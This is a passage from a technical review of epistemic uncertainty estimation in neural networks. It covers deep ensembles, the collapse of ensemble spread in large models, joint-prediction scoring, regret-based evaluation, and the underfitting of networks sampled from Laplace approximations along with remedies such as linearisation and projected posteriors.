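L̄ is the average loss of the individual members, L_pool is the loss of their pooled prediction, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The visible part of the epistemic loss, L̄ − L_pool, is the part that pooling removes. The invisible part, L_pool − E, includes the errors that the members share. The main results use a pool that averages log probabilities and rescales them, so that the visible part depends only on the predictions and not on which text follows. Averaging the probabilities themselves gave similar trends.

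The study covered 77 public checkpoints and 98 small character-level models that the team trained. The public checkpoints came from the Pythia, DataDecide, Delphi and Qwen families, among others. The test text came from a web crawl of August 2026, to limit overlap with the public models' training data. The ensembles contained separately trained models or, in some cases, models of similar size from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. None of the main results come from networks sampled from a weight distribution.

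Spread, the visible part of the epistemic loss, fell with the number of weights N roughly as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the family. The invisible part fell faster in every family, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33. A tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53% in the Delphi family, and by 17% and 32% in the character-level models. The visible share of the epistemic loss therefore grows with size. At the Delphi rates, a visible share of 20% would rise to 25% after a tenfold increase.

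How much the visible share grows depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put E at about 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is the natural-log unit, equal to 1.44 bits), within a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and the growth is small for some values in that range. The exponents for spread don't depend on E. As a check, the researchers replaced the unknown truth with the predictions of a fixed reference model, usually a larger one. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families, although its level depended on the reference.

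This check also produced evidence in favour of spread. In the larger public models, spread was better than either a model's own entropy or a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals at identifying the passages where the model was furthest from the reference. Spread changed little with more training data after an early phase, and it shrank when members shared part of their training. But a larger visible share doesn't make an ensemble the better predictor, since most of the ensembles still had a higher pooled loss than one larger model with the same total number of weights.

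### Randomness in training and in the data

The spread of a deep ensemble comes only from random starting weights and the random order of examples, so it leaves out the variation that a different sample of training data would cause. Jiménez and colleagues measured both sources of variation by drawing 20 data sets from a known process and training 10 networks on each. The spread of a 10-member deep ensemble was well below the variation across all these networks. Other methods also gave estimates that were too low overall. Some Bayesian methods gave higher estimates when data were scarce, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, not to a correct estimate of the variance.

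Jain and Bates defend deep ensembles by arguing that the source of uncertainty they miss, variation in the training data, is usually the smaller one. They started from the bootstrap, which imitates new data sets by randomly reweighting the examples in the old one. For most tasks, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted data sets. For ImageNet, they trained 10 networks on each of 10. They then split the mutual information into components from training randomness and from reweighting the data, and compared both with an ordinary deep ensemble.

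| Task | Data component, relative to training component | Deep ensemble's estimate, relative to training component | Deep ensemble's rough share of both components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News, topics of news articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The last column is the ratio of the other two, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.98 divided by 1.11. Training randomness was the larger component in every case, and ranking test inputs by the deep ensemble's uncertainty gave almost the same order as ranking them by that component, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. On the skin-lesion task, which had only 900 training images, a deep ensemble captured about half of the total.

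The theoretical part of this defence is weaker than the measurements. Jain and Bates proved that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate, if the model is correctly specified and the data determine a single best set of weights. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If both held and training found the best weights, every random start would end at the same network. The proof therefore has little bearing on training randomness, which was the larger component in all four experiments. It also doesn't cover the shared error that Jiménez and colleagues describe, because a correctly specified model has no such error.

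*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which disagreement caused by training randomness underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A hidden coin flip decides whether a certain kind of input has a label of 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The available data contain no such inputs and no information about the flip. Sampling from the exact posterior would produce equal numbers of networks predicting 0.9 and 0.1, with the same mutual information as in the drawing example, 0.53 bits (0.368 nats). A network trained on many repetitions of the problem instead learns to predict 0.5, which gives the lowest average loss. In ensembles of eight small networks, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, compared with the true value of 0.368 nats.

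This case applies to networks that learn from many small problems at once. For networks that fit a single data set exactly, Young analysed linear models with more weights than data points. In these models, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, whatever the data contain, so the estimate is right only if that scale happens to match the prior. Both results concern separately trained networks, and Young notes that a faithful posterior sample would have avoided the collapse. This supports sampling from a weight distribution, if that distribution is close enough to the posterior.

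In Young's example, the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, also conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. Mutual information counts the uncertainty about the coin as epistemic, but more data from the same source would not reduce it. Defenders can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, and that a few labels for the right kind of input would reveal the coin. Young answers that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one can collect, which abandons the definition as usually stated. Under either reading, a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data would not reduce uncertainty of this kind.

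### The collapse of spread in large networks

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed that disagreement can shrink without any gain in knowledge. If we divide 24 networks into two groups of 12 and treat each group's average as a single member, the two members nearly agree, because averages of 12 networks vary much less than single networks do. The 24 networks themselves have not changed. In an experiment with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, larger groups gave lower mutual information on out-of-distribution photographs of house numbers and were slightly worse at detecting them.

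Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many similar parts of itself. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ensembles of 10 small networks had a mean mutual information of 0.040. At 128 times the width, it was 0.010, while accuracy rose from 97.97% to 98.50%. To look for variety inside a wide network, Kirsch extracted 10 smaller networks from it by switching off different sets of its weights. Their mean mutual information on digits was 0.015, above the 0.010 of a real ensemble of equally wide networks. On out-of-distribution pictures of clothing, it was 0.086, below the real ensemble's 0.114. The extraction found variety in a single network, but Kirsch acknowledges that this doesn't prove internal averaging caused mutual information to fall as width increased.

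Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, traced part of the collapse to an arithmetic limit: mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. A tighter limit applies when the members are confident. Suppose there are two classes and ten members, and the pooled probability of "rabbit" is 0.01, so the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits. The mutual information is highest if nine members give "rabbit" a probability of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.1, but even then it is only 42% of the total. With 100 members, the mutual information could be the whole 0.08 bits, because 99 could give 0 and one could give 1.

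Christensen and colleagues proved this limit for two classes, and their simulations support it for more. They also trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights, using both deep ensembles and dropout. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and adding members raised that share. Drawing another member from a weight distribution takes much less compute than training one, so sampled ensembles can more easily avoid this limit, but drawing more members does not address the other causes of collapse.

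One defense of the measure is that the collapse did little harm in these tests. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the AUROC for telling digits from clothing by mutual information rose from 82.4% to 84.8% as the networks became wider. Christensen and colleagues also found better accuracy and better detection in larger networks. (Both papers give one accuracy per network size, without separating the members from the pool.) The measure can still rank inputs well even if all its values shrink. The results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest another defense, at least for language models, which is that larger models have less epistemic uncertainty and their spread shrinks more slowly than the error it misses. Neither defense helps someone who compares the value with a fixed threshold, because the same value means different things at different network sizes.

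### Joint predictions

Osband and colleagues propose judging an ensemble by its predictions for several labels at once. Suppose two people label the rabbit-or-duck drawing. If both members of the ensemble give "rabbit" a probability of 0.5, each of the four possible pairs of labels has a probability of 0.25. If the members give 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of "rabbit" twice is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, the same as for "duck" twice, and each mixed pair has a probability of 0.09. After one person answers "rabbit", the probability that the other does too is then 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, so the first label gives information about the second, as it should if the uncertainty is epistemic.

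Both ensembles have a log loss of exactly 1 bit on a single label, whatever people answer, so the usual score for the pooled prediction can't distinguish them, but the log loss on a pair of labels can.

| Share of people who answer "rabbit" | Expected loss for a pair, members at 0.9 and 0.1 | Expected loss for a pair, both members at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 1.68 bits | 2 bits |
| 50% | 2.38 bits | 2 bits |

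Disagreement among the sampled networks improves the joint score when there is something to learn and otherwise worsens it. The joint score, unlike the size of the spread, can therefore detect networks that disagree only because sampling made them inaccurate.

Osband and colleagues also proved that a low joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions, whereas a model with a low loss on single labels can still lead to choices no better than random guessing. They built a small additional network, the epinet, which takes a trained network's internal features and a random input, and changes the prediction with each random draw. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet had a lower joint loss than a deep ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's classification error or its loss on single labels. This result shows that joint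 loss can reveal differences that are hardly visible in single-label loss, but it isn't evidence for sampled ensembles, because the epinet isn't a distribution over the original network's weights.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the inputs. The labels of a few random photographs carry almost no information about each other, so a joint score may need to cover very many inputs at once to distinguish good ensembles from bad ones. Osband and colleagues used a special sampling scheme to keep the computation manageable.

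### Tests of an epistemic estimate

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a direct test for two-class problems. Among all inputs that receive the same set of member probabilities, the members' variance should equal their mean squared distance from the outcome's actual frequency. Two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a variance of 0.16. If the outcome occurs half the time, the mean squared distance is also 0.16 and the ensemble passes. If it occurs 80% of the time, the distance is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, so the variance is too low by 0.09.

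Hoarau presents this as a complement to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues. Shared error may be impossible to estimate in general, but an ensemble that passes the test can be trusted locally. By the squared-error identity, the mean squared distance minus the variance is the squared error of the pooled probability, so the test checks whether the pooled probability is right for each pattern of member predictions. This reveals shared error, but not damaged members whose mistakes cancel. For example, if every outcome is a fair coin flip and the members always give 0.9 and 0.1, they pass the test even though there is nothing to learn. Their loss on pairs of labels would reveal the damage.

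*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of epistemic uncertainty with regret, the extra expected loss of a prediction over the best possible prediction for the same input. For the pooled prediction of an exact posterior, the expected regret is the mutual information under log loss and the variance of the members' means under squared loss. Defenders of mutual information and variance can therefore argue that the measures estimate a useful quantity, expected regret, as long as the members come from the right distribution. The comparison uses the regret of each method's final prediction, which for an ensemble is the pooled one, so it doesn't assess single members.

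Computing regret requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary data sets don't contain. Paplhám and colleagues used data with many human labels per image, including CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked 14 methods, among them dropout, SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation and deep ensembles, by how well each method's epistemic estimate identified the images with high regret. They then ranked the same methods on the tasks researchers normally use to evaluate epistemic uncertainty.

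| Task on CIFAR-10H | Rank correlation with the regret ranking |
|---|---|
| Detecting similar out-of-distribution images | 0.18 |
| Detecting very different out-of-distribution images | 0.04 |
| Active learning (choosing which images to label next) | 0.18 |
| Selective prediction (declining to answer on risky images) | 0.96 |

The low values come from the tasks having different ideal scores rather than from noise, since two runs of the regret ranking with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.93. The best detector of out-of-distribution inputs depends only on how common an input is in each of the two sets, not on whether the prediction for it is wrong. In active learning, the best image to label is the one that most improves the retrained network across all inputs. On other image data sets with repeated labels, choosing images by their true regret did about as well as choosing at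 random, or worse. The AUROC for out-of-distribution detection is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that spread measures epistemic uncertainty in the sense of regret.

On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic components have a correlation of 0.87, because the networks err most on images that people also find ambiguous, so good estimates of the two should be correlated there as well. This also weakens a common complaint about the decomposition. Mucsányi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two estimates for the same inputs are strongly correlated, and took this as a sign that methods fail to separate them.

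On two of the other data sets, total risk and regret clearly differ, so separate estimates could be useful. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible choice of which images to answer. Combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one data set and 9% on the other, compared with using the better one alone.

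## Why can a sampled network be worse than the network it was built from?

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so most changes to the resulting point estimate worsen the fit to the training data. Sampling a network shifts the weights in a random direction, and how much this worsens the fit depends on the curvature of the loss and on the width and shape of the weight distribution.

### The cost of a small move

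Let the sampled weights be w = ŵ + ε, where ŵ is the point estimate and ε is noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. Let L be the average training loss per example, g its gradient at ŵ and H its curvature there. For small ε,

L(ŵ + ε) ≈ L(ŵ) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε.

The middle term averages to zero over many draws because the noise has mean zero. The last term is a sum of products ε_i ε_j, each multiplied by ½H_ij, and the average of ε_i ε_j is the covariance Σ_ij. The expected rise in loss is therefore

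½ tr(HΣ),

which is half the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. Noise is expensive where the loss is steeply curved and free where it is flat.

For the Laplace approximation, Σ = (N·H + αI)⁻¹, where N is the number of training examples and α is the prior's precision (one over its variance). If h_i is the curvature in direction i, the variance in that direction is 1/(N·h_i + α), and the expected rise becomes

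d_eff / (2N), with d_eff = Σ_i N·h_i / (N·h_i + α).

Each term of d_eff lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 in directions where the data constrain the weights far more tightly than the prior does, and close to 0 where the prior alone sets the width of the distribution, so d_eff counts the directions that the data constrain tightly. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) calls this term the contraction ratio, because it is the share of the prior variance that the data remove. Each direction that the data constrain tightly adds about 1/(2N) to the loss, however steep it is, because the distribution is narrower in steeper directions.

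In the one-weight model, N = 3, h = 1 and α = 1, so d_eff is 0.75 and sampling raises the loss by 0.125 per example, or 0.375 in total. As expected, the total is half the 0.75 increase in squared error, because the loss is half the squared error.

With d_eff = 1,000 and N = 50,000, the average sampled network's log loss is 0.01 nats per example higher than the original network's, which lowers the probability of the correct label by about 1% on a typical example. With d_eff = 500 and N = 1,000, the increase is 0.25 nats, which lowers that probability by about 22%. The ensemble's pooled prediction often does better than its average member.

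Edeling and Coveney took a network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of symbols, and added noise only along its one to three steepest directions. With the ordinary Laplace width, based on about 93,000 training symbols, the formula limits the increase in loss from noise in three directions to 3/(2 × 93,000), or 0.00002 nats per symbol. They also tried a much wider distribution, with N replaced by 1 in the covariance, which raises the limit to 1.5 nats. The original network generated 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. With noise of the ordinary width in three directions, it generated 8,732. With the wide distribution, it generated 6,863 for one direction, 5,279 for two and 4,435 for three.

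### Why real losses are larger

According to the formula, each flat direction adds almost nothing to the loss, but a large network has millions of them. A direction in which N·h_i is a hundredth of α adds about 0.0099 to d_eff. Ten million such directions add about 99,000, which, with 50,000 training examples, raises the loss by about 1 nat per example.

The small changes to individual weights also add up to a large distance. If each of 10 million weights has a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared distance between a sampled network and the point estimate is about 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000, so the distance is about 32. This distance typically varies by less than 0.01 between draws, so almost no draw lands near the point estimate, even though the density is highest there. For comparison, if the trained weights are typically 0.02 in size, the point estimate is only about 63 away from a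 network with all weights at zero. The quadratic approximation describes the loss close to the point estimate, and there is no reason to expect it to hold at a distance of 32.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows how the approximation fails. Suppose that 1,000 measurements at x = 1 have an average of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and that each weight has a prior variance of 1. The point estimate is then very close to w₁ = w₂ = 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes their product. The Gauss-Newton matrix therefore has no curvature in that direction, and the Laplace approximation keeps the full prior variance of 1 there. In the direction where both weights rise together, the variance is only 1/2,001. Here d_eff is about 1, so the predicted increase in loss is 0.0005 nats per example.

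A draw one standard deviation out along the flat direction has weights of 1.71 and 0.29, whose product is 0.5 instead of 1. Averaged over all draws, the loss rises by 0.375 nats, about 750 times the predicted increase. The average output is also 0.5, because the nonlinearity turns noise in the weights into an error that the members share. The pooled prediction is therefore badly wrong too, however many networks one draws. This can't happen in a linear model, where the members' errors cancel and their average output equals the centre's.

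### Noise across correlated weights

A diagonal covariance raises the loss of sampled networks further, even where the quadratic approximation holds. In the earlier example, where the training loss depends only on the sum of two weights, sampling raises the total training loss by 50 times the variance of that sum. With the full covariance, the variance is 0.01 and the loss rises by 0.5. A diagonal Gaussian that keeps each weight's own variance gives the sum a variance of 1, so the loss rises by 50.

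A diagonal Laplace approximation is narrower than that, because it inverts each weight's curvature as if the other weight were fixed. Each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the loss rises by 1. The excess loss is small with two weights, but it grows with the number of weights that can compensate for one another.

| Covariance | Rise in total loss, 2 weights | Rise in total loss, 1,000 weights |
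|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, inverting each weight's curvature | 1 | 495 |
| Diagonal, keeping each weight's variance | 50 | 49,950 |

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) attributes much of the underfitting in Bayesian deep learning to this mismatch and illustrates it with a quadratic curve fitted to two points. The curve has three coefficients, so every setting along a line in coefficient space fits both points exactly. That line usually runs at an angle to the axes, so a diagonal Gaussian can't align with it.

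The diagonal Laplace approximation puts more noise into the steep direction than the full covariance does, but far less noise into the flat ones. In the example with 1,000 weights, its draws land about 3 away from the centre, compared with 32 for the full covariance. This trade-off can work better in a strongly nonlinear network.

### The record of sampled Laplace approximations

Lawrence reported around 2000 that networks drawn from a Laplace approximation can fit badly. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) recounts that this Gaussian approximation can place much of its probability where the true posterior has very little. *Practical Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks via Adaptive Optimisation Methods* (2018) describes a common workaround, which was to tune both N and the prior variance on held-out data.

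Immer, Korzepa and Bauer measured how much worse sampled networks perform on image classification in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020). They used Kronecker factors for the covariance and tuned the prior separately for each method. Roy, Miani and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), with a covariance closer to the full Gauss-Newton one. They used a network of 44,000 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and one of about 270,000 for CIFAR-10, and pooled the predictions from 20 samples of the weights. The table gives accuracy on test images. The last column is for a linearised network, a remedy explained below.

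| Data and covariance | Point estimate | Sampled networks, pooled | Linearised network, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Kronecker factors | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Kronecker factors | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% |
| MNIST, nearly full | 98.8% | 15.7% | 93.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, nearly full | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, nearly full | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% |

Chance level is about 10% in every row. The 71.7% in the last row is better only because Roy and colleagues had to choose a very narrow prior to get usable draws, and they note that such a prior shrinks the uncertainty almost to zero.

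All these accuracies are for pooled predictions, and neither paper gives the test accuracy of a single member. But the members' average log loss can't be lower than the pooled log loss, which was 2.11 nats for the sampled networks of Immer and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and 3.67 nats for those of Roy and colleagues on MNIST. Giving every class the same probability would give a log loss of 2.30 nats. The pooled prediction on MNIST was worse than that, which requires confident mistakes.

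Immer and colleagues found the same failure in networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, which are small enough to use the full covariance, so the Kronecker factors can't be the main cause. On a small data set of handwritten digits, the log loss was 0.094 for the point estimate and 0.875 for the pooled sampled networks.

Low accuracy didn't always spoil the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. For the Fashion-MNIST classifier of Immer and colleagues, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.945 with the pooled sampled networks and 0.864 with the point estimate. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers was 0.689 with the pooled networks and 0.792 with the point estimate. A narrower version of the same distribution, which Ritter and colleagues had obtained in 2018 through an adjustment called damping, brought the pooled accuracy back to 91.2% on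 Fashion-MNIST and 80.8% on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.947 on the first task, still above the point estimate, but 0.783 on the second, slightly below it.

### Linearised predictions

The usual remedy is to keep the weight distribution but predict with the network's linear approximation around the point estimate:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ),

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The function is still nonlinear in the input x but linear in the weights. For the two-weight network at x = 1, it is w₁ + w₂ − 1. The draw with weights 1.71 and 0.29, for which the real network gives 0.5, now gives 1. The average cost over all draws is 0.0005 nats, as the quadratic formula predicts.

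MacKay linearised networks in 1992, though mainly for convenience. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) credits Foong and colleagues (2019) with proposing linearisation as a remedy for underfitting. Immer and colleagues extended it from numerical outputs to classification. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which are zero if the network is linear in its weights. The resulting Gaussian is therefore an approximate posterior for the linearised model, so Immer and colleagues argue that predictions should also come from that model.

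A classifier with one input and two weights, a slope and a shift, shows how this can happen. The label is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so only positive slopes fit the data. The Laplace approximation is symmetric around its centre and extends to negative slopes, so it can produce a network that predicts the two classes the wrong way round. With the same sampled weights, a version of the network linearised around the centre extrapolates from the trend there and gives a more sensible answer.

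Linearising keeps the average raw scores equal to those of the point estimate, but accuracy can still differ. In the experiments of Roy and colleagues, the linearised predictions were about 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the point estimate. One possible reason is the small number of draws. If the correct one of two classes leads by 2 in raw score at the point estimate, and this lead has a standard deviation of 10 across draws, then averaging the probabilities over infinitely many draws still favours the correct class, but averaging over 20 draws favours the wrong one more than one time in five. With more than two classes, even the exact average of the probabilities can favour a different class from the point estimate. The choice of prior may also matter. Roy and colleagues tuned it for the sampled networks and used it for both methods, whereas Immer and colleagues tuned it for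 each method and found a small gain in accuracy.

Miani and colleagues proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable for large networks, linearised predictions vary even on the training inputs. On average, the linearised members therefore still have the error that nearby draws cause, but they avoid the additional error from distant draws.

Edeling and Coveney compared predictions from sampled networks with linearised predictions on 1,000 noisy measurements of a sum of two sine waves. They added directions in order of decreasing curvature until the uncertainty intervals covered enough held-out points. The sampled networks needed 43 directions, and their average prediction became visibly worse. They suggest that sampling along the weakly curved directions moved the weights outside the region where the Laplace approximation is accurate. Linearising restored the average prediction, but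 even with 50 directions, the most they allowed, intervals meant to cover 95% of the points covered only about 40%. Much of the width of the sampled networks' intervals had come from their poor fit.

Computing a linearised draw requires the original network's derivatives for every input, and it does not produce a separate network with new weights that one could store or run. Good results for linearised predictions are therefore not evidence that the sampled networks are accurate.

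### Many weight settings for one function

Linearising improves the predictions, which is surprising because it adds an approximation. Roy and colleagues explain the improvement by the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. For example, many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. In such a network, multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A change of weights that preserves the function is called a reparameterisation, and a method is invariant to it if the method's results stay the same.

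In the two-weight network, all settings with w₁w₂ = 1 compute the same function. They form a curve, and the exact posterior follows it. The flat direction at the point estimate is the tangent to this curve. The Laplace approximation spreads its draws along the tangent, which soon leaves the curve, so the sampled networks compute different functions. In the linearised network, the settings that compute the same function form a straight line, so noise along it doesn't change the outputs on the training inputs.

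Roy and colleagues tested this explanation with a sampling method that takes many small steps, recomputes the curvature after each one and leaves out the flat directions. With the same prior as before and no linearisation, the pooled accuracy was 98.6% on MNIST, 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.9% on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that noise in the flat directions causes most of the loss in accuracy. It is weaker evidence that lack of invariance is the reason, because leaving out those directions also keeps the sampled networks much closer to the centre. Roy and colleagues say that reparameterisation only partly explains the failures. The classifier with a slope and a shift supports this, since its bad samples come from a lopsided posterior and not from rescaling.

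Their covariance calculation may also exaggerate the failure. For MNIST, they calculated at most 2,000 curved directions out of 44,000 and gave all the others the full prior variance. That is accurate only if the curvature they left out is small compared with α. Otherwise their distribution was wider than a true Laplace approximation, and the networks drawn from it were worse.

Other weight distributions did much better in the same experiments. On MNIST, the pooled accuracy was 98.9% for SWAG, 98.7% for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 97.6% for a diagonal Laplace approximation. The last-layer result makes sense because a network's raw scores are already linear in its final weights, so draws far from the centre cause no extra error in those scores. The diagonal version probably does better because its draws stay closer to the centre, as in the example with 1,000 weights. Roy and colleagues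 also report that the diagonal version needs a narrow prior and often becomes almost deterministic.

The lack of invariance has another consequence, which linearising doesn't remove. A two-weight network with weights 2 and 0.5 computes the same function as one with weights 1 and 1. But with the same prior variance, networks sampled around the first have an average output of 0.76, while those sampled around the second average 0.5. Weight decay favours the balanced weights, but training doesn't always reach them.

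Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, rescaled the weights of one trained Fashion-MNIST classifier in 20 ways that left its outputs unchanged. They then fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to each version, choosing the prior precision with the usual estimate of the marginal likelihood, p(D). The chosen precisions differed by a factor of up to 4.14, and the predicted probabilities for the same image and class differed by up to 0.26. Accuracy stayed close to 87.2%. Pal and Rai also proved that the uncertainty of linearised predictions depends on the scaling in the same way.

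One solution is to rescale every network to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the distribution. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with Kronecker factors, this raised average confidence from 53% to 64% and lowered the expected calibration error from 0.25 to 0.13, while accuracy stayed at 77%. Part of the uncertainty in the original approximation therefore came from the arbitrary scale of the weights.

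## How can the distribution be shaped so that its members stay accurate?

The Laplace approximation does not check how well a sampled network fits the data. Several newer methods require the distribution to produce networks that fit well. One restricts the noise to directions that do not change the predictions on the training data, and others widen the noise until the fit begins to worsen.

### Noise that leaves the training predictions unchanged

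A network with very many weights can move in some directions without changing its predictions on the training data, like the quadratic curve through two points in the previous section. Miani and colleagues draw noise only from such directions. Their weight distribution, which they call the projected posterior, is

w = ŵ + Pε, with ε ~ N(0, α⁻¹I),

where ŵ is the point estimate and α is the prior precision. P is the projection onto the null space of J, the matrix of derivatives of every training output with respect to every weight. The null space contains all moves v for which Jv = 0. Since Jv is the first-order change in the training predictions, none of these moves affects them to first order. In the linearised network there are no higher-order changes, so every member reproduces the point estimate's training predictions exactly.

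Computing the projection directly would require inverting a matrix with one row per training output. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and ten classes, the matrix would have 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. Miani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into batches. A move is in the null space of the whole data set only if it is in the null space of every batch, so they use alternating projections, a method von Neumann described in 1949.

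1. Draw a random noise vector v.
2. Take a batch of 16 images with derivative matrix J_b, and remove the part of v that would change their predictions: v ← v − J_bᵀ(J_b J_bᵀ)⁻¹ J_b v.
3. Do the same for every other batch.
4. Repeat the whole pass, because each correction partly undoes the earlier ones.

Suppose a network has three weights, and one training output depends on w₁ and another on w₁ + w₂. Noise of (1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1) after the first correction and (−0.5, 0.5, 1) after the second. The next pass ends at (−0.25, 0.25, 1), and every further pass halves the unwanted part. The noise therefore approaches (0, 0, 1), which changes only the weight that neither output uses.

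For CIFAR-10, each matrix to invert has only 160 rows, but drawing a member still takes a lot of computation. By the paper's estimate, t passes take about as much computation as t passes of training. Miani and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations for their small image classifiers.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with each Bayesian method's predictions pooled over 30 draws. The last column is the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers.

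| Method | Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Trained network | 89.4% | 0.422 | 0.874 |
| Projected posterior | Linearised network | 89.4% | 0.422 | 0.881 |
| Loss-projected posterior | Linearised network | 85.5% | 2.643 | 0.863 |
| SWAG | Sampled networks | 86.5% | 0.445 | 0.798 |
| Diagonal Laplace | Sampled networks | 87.2% | 0.465 | 0.836 |
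| Last-layer Laplace | Sampled networks | 89.4% | 0.406 | 0.811 |

The projected posterior matches the point estimate's accuracy, but its predictions come from the linearised network, so the result doesn't show that networks sampled from it are accurate. The comparison with SWAG and the diagonal Laplace approximation is also uneven, because those methods had to predict with the sampled networks themselves. Their accuracies varied by about 3 percentage points between runs, which is as large as the gap between them and the projected posterior.

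A linearised network can predict accurately even when the sampled networks do not, as the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x from the previous section shows. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the null space is the flat direction, and noise in that direction caused nearly all the extra loss under the ordinary Laplace approximation. The projection removes only the noise in the steep direction, so the sampled networks do about as badly as before, although the linearised network predicts 1 at x = 1 for every draw. Roy and colleagues left out the flat directions instead, and their sampled networks stayed accurate without linearising.

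Even in the linearised network, matching the point estimate makes the members' spread less useful for finding errors. Accuracy, log loss and average confidence on the test images are all within 0.001 of the point estimate's, so the members can hardly disagree on ordinary test images, including most of the 10.6% that the point estimate gets wrong. The spread can still detect house numbers, because the AUROC depends only on how inputs rank by spread.

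The method's main strength was detecting inputs unlike the training data. For a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits rose from 0.714 to 0.861. In a harder test, Miani and colleagues trained a network of 4 million weights on photographs of celebrities, leaving out everyone who was bald, wore glasses or had a moustache. The AUROCs for detecting these groups were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.66 with the projected posterior, and 0.71, 0.74 and 0.61 with a deep ensemble of ten networks. A linearised Laplace approximation without the projection reached 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64, so the projection contributed little to this result.

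### Limits of the projection

The null space can be too small to be useful. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, preserving every output on every training image would impose over a billion conditions, but the Swin transformer, an image classifier that Miani and colleagues used, has only 28 million weights. Their smaller classifiers may have the same problem. They trained a LeNet on MNIST, whose 60,000 training images and ten classes give 600,000 conditions, roughly ten times the number of weights in a standard LeNet.

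The ImageNet experiment used the loss-projected posterior, which preserves only the loss on each training image and so imposes one condition per image. The Swin transformer's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and its log loss rose from 1.358 to 1.427, while its expected calibration error fell from 0.136 to 0.107. These figures pool five draws, and the paper doesn't specify whether the draws were linearised. The guarantee for this version covers real networks only to first order. The change in each image's loss can grow with the square of the distance from the point estimate, and draws in millions of dimensions land far from it.

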